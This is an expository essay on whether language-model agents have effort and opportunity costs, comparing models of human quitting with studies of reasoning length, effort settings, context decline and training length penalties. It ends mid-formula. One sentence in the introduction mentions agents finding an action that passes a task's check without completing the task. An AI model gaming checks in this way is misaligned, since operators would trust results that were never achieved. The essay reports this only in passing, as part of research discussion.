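# What counts as effort cost and opportunity cost for a language-model agent

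## How models of human quitting define effort cost and opportunity cost

Psychologists, economists and biologists have built formal models of when people quit tasks before finishing them, and two quantities recur in these models. *Effort cost* is the value a decision-maker subtracts from an option because of the work it demands, which leads them to choose less work when all else is equal. *Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative use of the time or resources that a task takes up. A student who stops doing a page of algebra because it is hard is responding to an effort cost, whereas one who stops because a film starts in ten minutes is responding to an opportunity cost.

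Software now faces a similar decision. An *agent*, in the sense common in AI research, is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, reading the results and deciding whether to go on. Agents repair programs, search the web and run experiments, and some of their failures on long tasks resemble human ones. They persist with an approach that is very unlikely to succeed, stop when further work would probably have helped, or find an action that passes the check on a task without completing the task. It is unclear how the models of human quitting would apply to these failures, because an agent has no muscles to tire and usually no other activity to give up, so it has no obvious effort cost or opportunity cost. What could count as either cost depends on the requirements of each human model, which differ considerably.

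Both costs differ from *effort spent*, which is the amount of work done, whether or not that work is counted as a cost. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, a 2025 review by Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, separates the exertion of effort from the perception of it and treats the two as partly independent. It also notes that a task, such as making out a degraded image, can be difficult without being effortful.

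### Measuring effort cost

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a law of less work, under which an organism gradually learns to choose the less laborious of two actions that bring the same reward equally often. Hull meant physical work, but psychologists assumed for decades that the law also applied to thinking. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) found no direct experimental test of that assumption, so they ran six experiments to test it.

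In their first experiment, 43 people chose a card from one of two face-down decks on a screen on each of 500 trials. Each card showed a coloured number. Participants judged whether a blue number was below five or whether a purple number was even. The colour matched that of the previous trial 90% of the time in one deck but only 10% of the time in the other, so people who chose the second deck had to switch between the two judgments more often. Such switching demands *cognitive control*, the capacity to override habit in favour of a current goal. The experimenters told participants that they could choose freely and favour a deck if they came to prefer it, but not how the decks differed.

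On average they took the easier deck on 68% of trials, and 36 of the 43 took it more often than the other.

A preference for the easier deck does not by itself establish an effort cost, because that deck was also faster and produced slightly fewer errors (1.7% against 2.6%), so people might have chosen it to save time or avoid mistakes. Kool and colleagues controlled for speed by announcing that the session would last an hour whatever the participants did. To check the role of errors, they looked at the 14 people who made more mistakes on the easy deck and found that they still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve participants denied having noticed any difference between the decks, even after the experimenters described it, but they chose the easy one on 71% of trials. So the bias does not depend on people knowing about it or being able to report it.

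*The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* replicates the result in a much larger sample. About 800 people did a similar task and chose the low-demand option 65% of the time. Those with higher IQ scores avoided demand somewhat more (a correlation of 0.21), which counts against the idea that people avoid hard work only because they can't do it.

Demand selection shows which task people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measured the strength of that preference with a method that economists use to study delay and risk. Participants did the N-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant judges whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Raising N increases the load on memory without making the task longer.

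After practising every level, participants chose between repeating a harder level for $2.00 and repeating the 1-back for a smaller sum, which started at $1.00. The 1-back offer rose whenever they chose the harder task and fell whenever they chose the 1-back, and each adjustment was half the size of the last. Someone who first chose the 4-back would next be offered $1.50 for the 1-back, and if they then chose the 1-back, the offer would drop to $1.25. After six choices the steps were down to about a cent and a half, and the final offer was taken as the amount that made the two options equally attractive. Participants then had to repeat one of the tasks they had chosen for the money offered. They were paid for keeping up their effort, regardless of their scores.

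The 25 younger adults valued $2.00 for doing the 4-back as much as $0.98 for doing the 1-back, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. For the 25 older adults, the equivalent was $0.40, so they would give up $1.60. People also perform worse at higher levels, so part of this could be a dislike of failing. But higher levels still lowered the value of the offer in both groups when Westbrook and colleagues included accuracy and response time in their statistical models.

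Participants varied very widely around the averages, and some always chose the easier level while others always chose the harder one. People who scored higher on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys thinking, were more willing to do the harder levels, although the trait accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* links the same trait to an outright preference for more load. For some people, then, the cost of mental effort may be zero or negative, so it would be a mistake to assume an effort cost without measuring it in each decision-maker.

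Neither method explains where the cost comes from. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* sorts the usual explanations into energy the task uses, more pleasant tasks the person gives up, and processing bottlenecks. It also proposes that the processing units serving effort weaken with use. Otto and colleagues describe an information-theoretic account in which the cost grows with the distance between what a person would do by default and what the task makes them do, so an unusual response is costly even if it is short. The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

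### Effort as a signal of opportunity cost

Robert Kurzban, Angela Duckworth, Joseph Kable and Justin Myers adopted the explanation based on forgone alternatives in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (2013), which treats effort cost as a kind of opportunity cost.

1. Some mental mechanisms, above all those behind executive function (working memory, deliberate attention, the control of impulses), can serve only a few tasks at a time.
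2. Giving them to one task therefore takes them away from others. The cost of the present task is the value of the best thing the same mechanisms could be doing.
3. The mind keeps estimating this cost and compares it with the benefit of carrying on.
4. The person experiences the result as a feeling of effort. In a phrase that Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, quote from the article, the feeling is "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of continuing.
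5. The feeling pushes the person to move the mechanisms to a better use. They ease off, or they leave.

In this sequence, tiredness during a long task reflects a change in the balance of values rather than the depletion of a resource. The alternative to the task doesn't have to be another job. *Feeling the force* focuses on daydreaming, which is immediately rewarding and which a person can begin at any moment by diverting some capacity from the task. This account predicts that a demanding version of a task should feel more effortful than an easy one, because it leaves less capacity for daydreaming during the task. It also predicts that if the reward is fixed, the balance of cost and reward should worsen as the task goes on, until the person withdraws effort.

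Holton and Holton illustrate the model with numbers. Suppose reading a difficult book is worth 10 units to you and watching television is worth 5. Reading is the better choice, but it has an opportunity cost of 5, the value of the television you give up, and it feels like work. Half an hour later the book has become gripping and is worth 15. Television is still worth 5, so the opportunity cost is the same, but reading no longer feels like an effort. The feeling must therefore depend on the alternative's value relative to that of the current task, which is how Kurzban and colleagues define it.

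Physical effort is a problem for this theory. It predicts that someone cycling up a steep hill to a party will find the climb nearly effortless if the party is good enough, but Holton and Holton point out that the climb still feels hard however good the party is. They also object that many costs influence a decision without feeling like effort. A child who turns off the television to avoid a teacher's rebuke is responding to a cost, but watching television never felt effortful. They propose instead that effort is what we feel when we resist a signal such as pain, fatigue or frustration. These are good objections to a theory of the *feeling*, but they are much weaker against the claim that people stop when something else is worth more, which is the claim that makes this a model of quitting.

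Task difficulty is a more serious problem for the model. In a commentary on the article, *Opportunity cost calculations only determine justified effort*, Gendolla and Richter (2013) concluded that the model holds only where the demand of a task is unknown or unspecified. Their argument rests on an older theory of motivation in which people avoid wasting effort. People put in as much effort as the task requires if success matters enough to justify it, and they give up when the task requires more than success is worth or becomes impossible. For example, a person who is offered a large prize for solving an easy sum thinks no harder than the sum requires. Opportunity costs could set the most effort a person is willing to make, but below that limit the difficulty of the task determines how much effort they actually make.

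Kurzban and colleagues answered their commentators in the same issue of the journal and stood by the cost-benefit approach. Their model can represent difficulty as the spare capacity that a hard task takes away from daydreaming. Whether this is enough depends on how opportunity cost is defined, which Otto and colleagues examine using the N-back. Daydreaming is worth the same to a person whether they are doing the 2-back or the 3-back. If the cost of the task is the value of the next-best activity, it should be equal in both, but people find the 3-back more costly. If instead some capacity stays free during the task, and less of it at higher levels, the cost rises with N as it should. The model therefore explains the difference only under the second definition, and Otto and colleagues consider the definition under-constrained.

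Their complaint seems right, because unless someone measures spare capacity separately, a supporter of the model can always infer from the choice itself that capacity was scarce. Westbrook and Braver (2013) similarly warned in their commentary that some of the model's predictions may be untestable without the tools of behavioural economics. Bruyneel and Dewitte added that weighing costs against benefits itself uses executive function, so a person whose executive function is under strain may get the comparison wrong. This would let the model accommodate both worse performance after earlier exertion and reversals of that effect.

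Hagger (2013), in *The opportunity cost model*, raised the objection most relevant to non-human decision-makers. If no next-best task exists, the cost of continuing is zero, and the model implies that a person would persist indefinitely, which he thought implausible. The case hardly arises for humans, who can always rest or daydream, but it does arise for anything built to do one task that has nothing else to turn to.

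### The expected value of control

A different model keeps the effort cost as a separate term and adds the chance of success. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, ask how a brain should decide what to concentrate on and how hard. They propose that it picks whichever "control signal" has the highest value under this equation:

$$\text{EVC}(signal, state) = \sum_i \Pr(outcome_i \mid signal, state)\cdot \text{Value}(outcome_i) - \text{Cost}(signal)$$

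EVC is the expected value of control. A *signal* has an identity (which task to work on) and an intensity (how much concentration to give it). The *state* is the current situation, including the task's difficulty and the person's motivation. Each *outcome* is something that might follow, such as a correct answer or an error, and Pr is its probability given the signal and the state. The equation multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and subtracts the cost of the signal, which increases with intensity.

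The value of an outcome is the immediate reward plus the highest expected value of control available from the new situation, discounted because it lies in the future. So an attempt that fails can still be worth making if it leaves the person better placed for the next one.

Suppose a person has a single attempt at a puzzle, with nothing to follow, and solving it is worth 10. Full concentration gives a 60% chance of success at a cost of 4, for an expected value of 2. A half-hearted try gives a 20% chance at a cost of 1, for an expected value of 1, so the person concentrates. Now suppose an hour of failures has taught them that the chances are only 30% and 5%. Full concentration is now worth −1 and the half-hearted try −0.5, so they stop. They stop because their belief about success has changed, while the prize and the cost of concentrating have stayed the same. Doubling the prize would bring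 the value of full concentration back up to 2 and keep the person at work.

In this example, the only alternative to the task is doing nothing, which has a value of zero. Any other tasks would enter the model as signals with their own values, and the person would pick the best. Shenhav and colleagues assume the cost term rather than derive it, and support it with the demand-selection and discounting experiments. Their paper also assigns the calculation to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, but the equation can describe behaviour even if the calculation happens elsewhere in the brain.

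Later experiments support the part of the equation that concerns payoffs. In *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) varied how much people could earn by performing well and how much getting the reward depended on their performance rather than on factors they couldn't influence. People exerted more cognitive control when the reward was larger and when their effort made more difference to whether they got it. So even when the reward is the same, people try less if they believe that trying harder won't help.

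### Leaving at the right moment

The *marginal value theorem*, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, comes from the study of feeding animals. An animal feeds in a patch, such as a bush with berries, and finds food more and more slowly as it strips the bush. Other bushes exist, but getting to one takes time during which it eats nothing. When should it move on? In the simple case where all patches are alike, it should leave at the time *t* for which

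$$g'(t) = \frac{g(t)}{t + \tau}$$

Here *t* is the time since the animal arrived in the patch, *g(t)* is the total amount of food it has gained there by then, and τ (tau) is the travel time to the next patch. The slope *g′(t)* is the rate at which it is gaining food at that moment. The right-hand side is the food gained per minute, averaged over a whole cycle including travel. The rule is to leave when the current rate falls to that average. The equation above comes from maximising the average, *R(t) = g(t)/(t + τ)*, by setting its derivative to zero and rearranging.

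Suppose a bush yields *g(t) = 60t/(t + 4)* berries after *t* minutes, so that an animal has 30 after four minutes and can never get more than 60. If the next bush is four minutes away, the animal should leave after four minutes, when its gathering rate has fallen to 3.75 berries a minute. That equals its average over the eight-minute cycle, 30/8. If the next bush is nine minutes away, the animal should stay at the same bush for six minutes, until the rate has fallen to 2.4. It should stay longer because the longer trip lowers the opportunity cost of each minute at the bush.

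As τ grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and the animal should stay for as long as the bush yields anything. If it has nowhere else to go, it should never leave. Charnov's rule, though derived differently, thus gives the same result that Hagger found implausible in the opportunity-cost model. In both cases the reason to leave is the value of being elsewhere, so there is no reason to leave without an alternative.

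The theorem is harder to apply to problem-solving, because a forager gathers berries one by one but someone hunting a bug gains nothing until they find it. So *g(t)* must be read as an expected gain, and its slope depends on the chance of finding the solution in the next minute, which means a belief about success is involved after all. That chance may also rise as the searcher rules out possibilities, whereas the simple rule assumes diminishing returns. Effort cost can also affect when people leave. Otto and colleagues mention foraging experiments in which human participants must do demanding mental work to travel to a new patch, so their reluctance to leave a poor patch measures how costly they find the work. A participant who stays too long may have misjudged the alternatives or may be avoiding that work.

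### Depletion and sunk cost

The *depletion model*, associated with the psychologist Roy Baumeister, treats self-control as a store that runs down with use. Someone who has spent an hour resisting biscuits has less left for a hard puzzle and gives up on it sooner. For a time, the leading candidate for the store was glucose, which Young, who writes a blog on learning, calls wildly implausible in hindsight. He also points out that a reward or a change in people's beliefs about willpower can restore persistence, though neither should refill the store. The basic effect has not replicated well either. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues published a coordinated test by 23 laboratories that found an effect close to zero. Few researchers would now rely on the original version, but *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* keeps the idea that work itself wears something down, since its processing units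 weaken as they work.

A *sunk cost* is past spending that nobody can recover and that should not by itself affect whether to continue. The *sunk-cost effect* is the tendency to continue because of it. In the best-known demonstration, from 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer gave some buyers of theatre season tickets an unexpected discount. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although everyone held the same tickets. Unlike the other models, this one includes only a reason to stay, which gets stronger the longer a failing effort has lasted.

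The five models differ in the variables they need:

| Model | When the person stops | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity-cost model | When another use of the same mental capacity is worth more than the task | An alternative, and a capacity that the task and the alternative compete for |
| Expected value of control | When no level of concentration is worth its cost, or another task has a higher value | A cost of effort, a belief about success, and a value for each outcome |
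| Marginal value theorem | When the current rate of return falls to the overall average | An alternative with a known rate of return, and a travel time |
| Depletion | When too little of the store is left | A store that runs down with use |
| Sunk-cost effect | Later than the prospects justify | A history of spending |

The models depend on different variables, so an experimenter can tell them apart by changing one variable at a time. A better alternative should make people leave sooner under the opportunity-cost model and the marginal value theorem, but should make no difference to someone whose store is empty. Telling people that success is less likely directly lowers the expected value of control. Changing what a person has already spent, while holding the prospects fixed, should matter only to someone subject to the sunk-cost effect. Researchers can use the same manipulations on an agent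 if it has the variable in question.

### The parts of an agent

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of one, and produces them one at a time. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to a *harness*, software that runs the model's tools, supplies its context and can stop it. The harness gives the model a task and a description of the available tools, such as a command line or a search engine. The model writes some reasoning and a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing again. One such cycle, from a model output to the result of its action, is a *turn*. The model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, so on a long task the harness may have to cut or summarise earlier text. The loop ends when the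 model writes a final answer instead of another action, or when the harness stops it at a limit on turns, tokens or money. How readily a model writes a final answer depends partly on *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of output that earned high rewards more likely.

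## The view that only the operator pays

One view is that an agent has no effort cost. The *operator*, the person or company that runs the agent, pays for every token, and the agent only does the work. Similarly, a washing machine works harder on a heavy cycle than on a light one, but the household pays for the electricity and the machine has no preference between cycles. On this view, an agent can exert a great deal of effort and still have zero effort cost.

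Billing does work this way. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of documentation for developers, explains that customers are billed for these thinking tokens as output. The model also does not tire. Its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it runs, so the same network produces the first token and the thousandth. Producing one token creates no aversion to producing the next. A runner's legs hurt more with each mile, but nothing builds up in a language model as it writes except the text.

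If this is right, the expected value of control predicts that an agent with no effort cost and nothing else to do should keep trying as long as it has any chance of success. In the earlier puzzle example, the person stopped because an expected gain of 3 did not justify a cost of 4. With a cost of zero, any expected gain above zero would justify going on. If the agent gives up early, the reason must be a mistaken belief about its chances or something the theory leaves out.

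Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives a more general reason to doubt that machines share human costs. He argues that three limits shape human intelligence: a person has one lifetime to learn in, has one brain of fixed capacity, and cannot copy what it contains into another brain. Machines need not face these limits, because their builders can buy more data and processors and can copy what one system learns into the next. GPT-3, for example, trained on over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to talking without a break for more than 5,000 years.

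His example of the Rubik's cube shows how a limit on computation leads people to economise on thought. No scrambled cube is more than 20 moves from its solution, but finding the shortest route takes a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves and a method that fits in a short booklet. They accept extra moves because the method saves them thinking. Griffiths describes this kind of economy with *rational metareasoning*, a theory of which computations are worth doing. The reasoner picks the computation *c* that maximises

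$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_{p_c(x\mid a)}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here *a* is an action, *x* is an outcome, *u(x)* is the outcome's value, and *p_c* is the reasoner's estimate of the probabilities after doing the computation. Like the expected value of control, the formula subtracts a cost from a benefit. In a person, the cost reflects the brain's limited capacity for everything it must do. But an operator who needs ten tasks done can run ten copies of an agent, so giving one task to a copy takes nothing away from the other nine. That removes the first step of the opportunity-cost model, in which tasks compete for the same few mechanisms.

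Griffiths allows for exceptions, such as a space probe that must act on its own with little power and a slow link to Earth. His argument shows that machines can operate without a cost of computation, but it leaves open whether any particular machine does.

The boldest version of the view comes from Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts. Some prompts offered $0.50 for each correct answer, some ruled out payment, and some told the model that it was a human participant. Average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% under every prompt. Belotti and colleagues conclude that language models have "no effort margin to adjust", because each query triggers a fixed computation.

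This view goes too far. The network does a similar amount of computation for every token, but the number of tokens can vary a great deal, and the experiment compared the prompts only on accuracy, not length. A promise of money that never arrives may also be worth nothing to a model, in which case it would change nothing in the equation, however large the cost of effort was. The experiment shows that promised pay does not change these models' accuracy, but it leaves open whether the amount of work a task requires affects their behavior.

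### Token counts and human response times

Several research groups have compared the length of a model's reasoning with the time people take on the same problems. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported that reasoning length in the model DeepSeek-R1 predicted human response times, with an average correlation of 0.57 across items within a task and a correlation of 0.97 across the averages of seven tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, asked whether the match depends on how much reasoning the user requests. They ran two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on six of the tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and causal judgments. Each model did every task at low, medium and high effort settings.

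Within tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. Across the six task averages, the correlation was about 0.89 at all three settings. Carrying slows people down in sums written in digits but not reliably in sums written in words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern.

Hu and Wang infer that training fixes how a model distributes its reasoning over easy and hard items, and that the effort setting only caps the total. The evidence for the second part is weak, because the setting hardly changed the length of the reasoning, and on arithmetic it made almost no difference. The study therefore can't show that the correlation would persist if the length changed substantially. Hu and Wang acknowledge that their statistical tests for an effect of the setting were inconclusive.

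Two other studies address obvious objections to the match. One objection is that models might have learned from rewarded examples to give long answers to certain problems. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) used content-moderation dilemmas that have no correct answer to reward, and harder dilemmas still lengthened both the models' reasoning and people's response times. The other objection is that long items might take everyone longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of inference to the best explanation, controlled for item length and still found a correlation.

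Models do not always reason longer on problems that are harder for people. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, used Italian pseudowords, which are invented strings that look like words. One item asks whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" is closer in meaning to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). Two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, answered 50 such items in each of two experiments, under two prompts. Of the eight correlations between reasoning tokens and human response times, only one was statistically significant (0.28, p = 0.046), and one such result in eight tests is weak evidence of a relationship. In one experiment, o4-mini used somewhat more tokens on items that people disagreed about, but DeepSeek-R1 did not. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may lack the cues that people use here, since the models split pseudowords into fragments that often carry no meaning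 in Italian.

Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the model has an effort cost. A program that sorts names takes longer on longer lists, and so do people sorting the same lists by hand, so their times would correlate strongly. But the program would have no tendency to avoid long lists. Response times and token counts measure effort spent, and they show that harder items take more work. An effort cost shows up only when the decision-maker can choose between more work and less. Kool and colleagues therefore had to offer people two decks, but none of these comparisons offered the model an easier item.

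### The effort setting and who does the optimising

Operators do choose between more work and less. Many reasoning models now have an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, which changes how much the model reasons without changing its weights. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared the levels on eight models and four benchmarks. Two benchmarks consist of single questions in mathematics and science. In the other two, an agent takes many turns to work in a command line or repair real software.

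On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where the extra effort was unnecessary, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Typical increases were smaller. GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, cost 2.5 times as much per command-line task at its highest tested level as at low. On software repairs, its cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it made 28 calls to the model per task instead of 15. Each call processes the whole history again, so cost rises faster than the number of calls. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-luna, a cheaper model, made about four times as many calls on command-line tasks as at low effort and cost 4.6 times as much.

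The setting also changes what agents do. At higher levels they check their own work more and search more often for existing solutions. They usually solve more tasks overall, but they fail some that they solved at a lower level. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol from its second-highest level to its highest, it newly solved five command-line tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. They ran each of these tasks once per level, so chance accounts for some of the changes.

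Sun and colleagues describe the setting as closer to a fixed multiplier on computation than to an upper limit, whereas Hu and Wang concluded the opposite. The two studies may both be right about their own models. Hu and Wang gave short puzzles to two models from one family, while Sun and colleagues used long agentic tasks, which leave far more room for extra work. Developers also build the setting in different ways, such as cutting reasoning off at a limit or training the model to respond to a keyword.

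The best evidence for the operator view is the unnecessary work agents do on easy tasks. According to the theory Gendolla and Richter defended, people put in no more effort than a task requires, but these agents do far more than an easy task requires if the operator has chosen a high effort level.

Sun and colleagues then tried a simple policy in which the agent starts at the lowest level and, if an external check finds the answer wrong, makes a fresh attempt at the highest. For every model on every benchmark, this did at least as well as always using the highest level. The median saving was 25% on the mathematics problems, 42% on the science questions and, with access to existing fixes blocked, 16% on software repairs. On command-line tasks, the policy saved money for four models and cost more for the other four.

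The comparison slightly favors the policy, because the policy gets two attempts and the alternative gets one. When Sun and colleagues checked this on another set of software tasks, two attempts at the highest level solved more tasks than the policy did. GPT-5.6-sol solved 79.9% that way, at $6.04 a task, and 76.8% under the policy, at $3.80 a task.

A rule outside the model does the optimising. It decides when to use more effort, based on a check that is also outside the model. Sun and colleagues also tried letting the models decide. They described each task, explained that longer thinking takes more money and time, and asked the models to choose the lowest effort level that would still succeed. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. This may only mean that the models are bad at judging difficulty in advance, which wouldn't rule out an effort cost, since a person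 who misjudges a task still has one. But the simple policy's saving did not come from any reluctance in the model to use more effort.

The same study also estimates an opportunity cost, and this too falls on someone other than the agent. Valuing the user's waiting time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour raises the cost of GPT-5.6-sol's easy software repairs at the highest level from $1.24 to $4.62. The user could have spent that time on something else, but the agent had nothing else to do.

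### Declining accuracy and the depletion model

Agents' accuracy often falls over a long task, which at first makes the depletion model seem to fit them better than it fits people. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15 even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns kept falling.

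A tired clerk adding up figures might produce the same curve. The way a language model works rules out that explanation, however. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token:

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n;\ \theta)$$

The *x*'s are tokens, with *x₁* to *xₙ* already in the context, and θ is the model's weights. Running the model does not change θ, so earlier work can affect the next token only through the text it has left in the context. Two runs with the same context have the same probabilities for the next token, even if one follows hours of work and the other has just begun.

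Sinha and colleagues tested the role of that text by writing the history themselves. They gave models a record of earlier turns with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower when the record contained more errors. It was much higher with an error-free record, though still below accuracy on the first turn. Accuracy fell even though the models had done none of the work in these records. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before answering.

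Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found that the decline also depends on the part of the task being measured. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed 400 records in a row, numbering each one and flagging any it had seen before. It got worse at flagging repeats in the second half, mainly because it missed repeats of much earlier records and flagged new records as repeats. Its numbering, however, was correct on all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in every run.

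In another test he changed one number in the model's history by ten. The error persisted in all 20 runs, but when he stated the true number before each new record, the model was correct again within two steps. A clerk losing count from exhaustion would not recover that fast. Serval also cites experiments in which length alone did some harm, even when the extra text was blank space, so content is not the whole explanation, though length is also a property of the context.

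This is why the remedies for declining accuracy in agents involve editing text. Anthropic calls the decline "context rot" and offers developers tools that summarise earlier parts of a conversation or delete old results. Clearing the context immediately returns the model to its starting condition, but also removes any useful information. Rest has no effect, so an agent left idle overnight with the same context is just as likely to make an error in the morning.

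Depletion predicts the opposite in both cases, because a store drained by work should refill with rest and should stay low if someone only hides the record of the work. A long context can still lead an agent to stop by causing more mistakes, which make success less likely. But the expected value of control already includes the agent's chance of success.

### A cost defined by behaviour

The operator view is right about the bill, the weights and the absence of fatigue. The main reply is that effort cost depends on none of these. The models of quitting define it by what an agent chooses, which is why it showed up even in people who noticed no difference between the two decks. If an agent's choices respond to a penalty on work, it has an effort cost in these models' sense, whoever pays for the tokens.

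Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, ran the closest thing to a demand-selection experiment on language models. They offered 20 models two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, and each model had to do the version it chose. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (inventing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). The pairs ranged from 5 and 10 items to 80 and 160, with smaller numbers for metaphors. Among tasks that needed the same number of output tokens, the models usually chose the short version more often for tedious work than for creative work. This gap tended to be larger in more capable models.

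A washing machine makes no such choices. The result is also a problem for the view that tokens themselves are the agent's cost, because choices differed even when token counts were equal. Among models that always reason before answering, the more capable ones leaned towards longer creative tasks, similar to people who enjoy thinking and choose the harder version of the N-back memory task.

This result does not yet prove an effort cost. A model might choose a list of 80 conversions over one of 160 because the longer list gives it more chances to make a mistake, and Wang and colleagues do not report a check on errors like the one Kool and colleagues made. The longer creative task may also seem more valuable, since it produces more jokes or metaphors. And the models chose once, before starting, whereas an agent that quits decides to do so in the middle of a task. A cleaner test would offer two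 routes to the same answer with equal chances of success, swap which one is longer, and see whether the model keeps choosing the shorter one. Experiments that state a price in the prompt come closer to this.

A definition based on behaviour includes systems that respond to a price without minding it, such as a route planner set to avoid tolls. Someone might object that this is too generous, but a model of quitting has to predict when the agent will stop, and it can do so without settling whether the agent minds anything. Charnov's rule similarly predicts when an animal will leave a bush without describing how hunger feels.

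Where the cost comes from matters more, because it determines what would change the agent's behaviour. A route planner avoids tolls because the driver chose that setting, and it will stop avoiding them when the driver changes the setting. Similarly, if an agent economises only because its instructions mention a budget, the cost is still the operator's. Wang and colleagues mentioned no cost, however, so whatever made their models prefer the shorter tedious task was already in the weights and must have come from training.

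## The view that training sets the cost

Reinforcement learning can put a preference for less work into a model's weights. While an agent practises on tasks, its developer can subtract an amount from its reward for every token, turn or tool call it uses. On another view of the agent's costs, this *training penalty* is its effort cost. The penalty no longer applies after training, but the agent should still economise because training rewarded it for doing so.

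The penalty fits neatly into the expected value of control, whose equation ends with the cost of concentrating. *Understanding cingulotomy’s therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models* describes that last term as an intrinsic cost of exerting control. Researchers have to infer its size from people's choices, whereas the developer of an agent writes it into the training program. If a grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the penalty is λ (lambda) for each of *L* tokens, the expected reward in training is

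$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid L) - \lambda L$$

The sum over outcomes reduces to the probability of success, *L* stands for how hard the agent tries, and λ*L* replaces the cost term.

### How long to work at a given price

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, write this reward as Acc(*L*) − λ*L*, where Acc(*L*) is the share of problems a model gets right when it uses *L* tokens. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

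$$\frac{d\,\text{Acc}}{dL} = \lambda$$

The model should continue until one more token adds only as much accuracy as it costs.

Suppose accuracy follows the curve Acc(*L*) = 1 − exp(−*L*/2000), which rises quickly and then levels off. Its slope is exp(−*L*/2000)/2000. Setting that equal to λ and solving for *L* gives

$$L = 2000 \,\ln\frac{1}{2000\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 0.00005 per token, the best length is about 4,605 tokens and accuracy is 0.90. Doubling the penalty cuts the best length to about 3,219 tokens and accuracy to 0.80. At 0.0005 per token, the penalty for even the first token equals the accuracy it adds, so the model should answer without reasoning.

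Liu and colleagues conclude that any constant penalty on reasoning makes a model stop before its accuracy has peaked. Their method changes the penalty during training. Early on, it favours longer reasoning on problems the model gets wrong, and once accuracy levels off, it penalises that reasoning. Effort cost can therefore be negative for a while, as it seems to be for people who enjoy thinking. The loss of accuracy may be small at the penalties developers use. In experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that length penalties mainly affect how efficiently a model learns and have little effect on its final accuracy.

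The formula for the best length assumes that the model cannot tell whether it has succeeded. An agent that can run tests does find out, so it has to decide when to give up. Suppose half of its tasks are impossible, and on the other half each token has a 1 in 2,000 chance of completing the work. Every token without success makes it more likely that the current task is impossible. The agent should quit when the chance of success on the next token has fallen to λ. If λ is 0.00005, it should quit after about 4,390 tokens, when there is a 90% chance that the task is impossible. If λ is doubled, it should quit after about 2,770 tokens, when that chance is 80%. If λ is zero, it should never quit.

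A penalty on tokens avoids the problem Hagger found in the opportunity-cost model, because it gives the agent a reason to stop even if it has nothing else to do.

### Discounting charges only for success

Developers can also favour short runs by *discounting*, which makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ (gamma), a number slightly below 1, once for every token after the first. With γ at 0.9999, a correct answer after 1,000 tokens earns about 0.90, and one after 5,000 tokens earns about 0.61. When γ is close to 1, the expected reward is approximately

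$$p\,\bigl(1 - (1-\gamma)(L_s - 1)\bigr)$$

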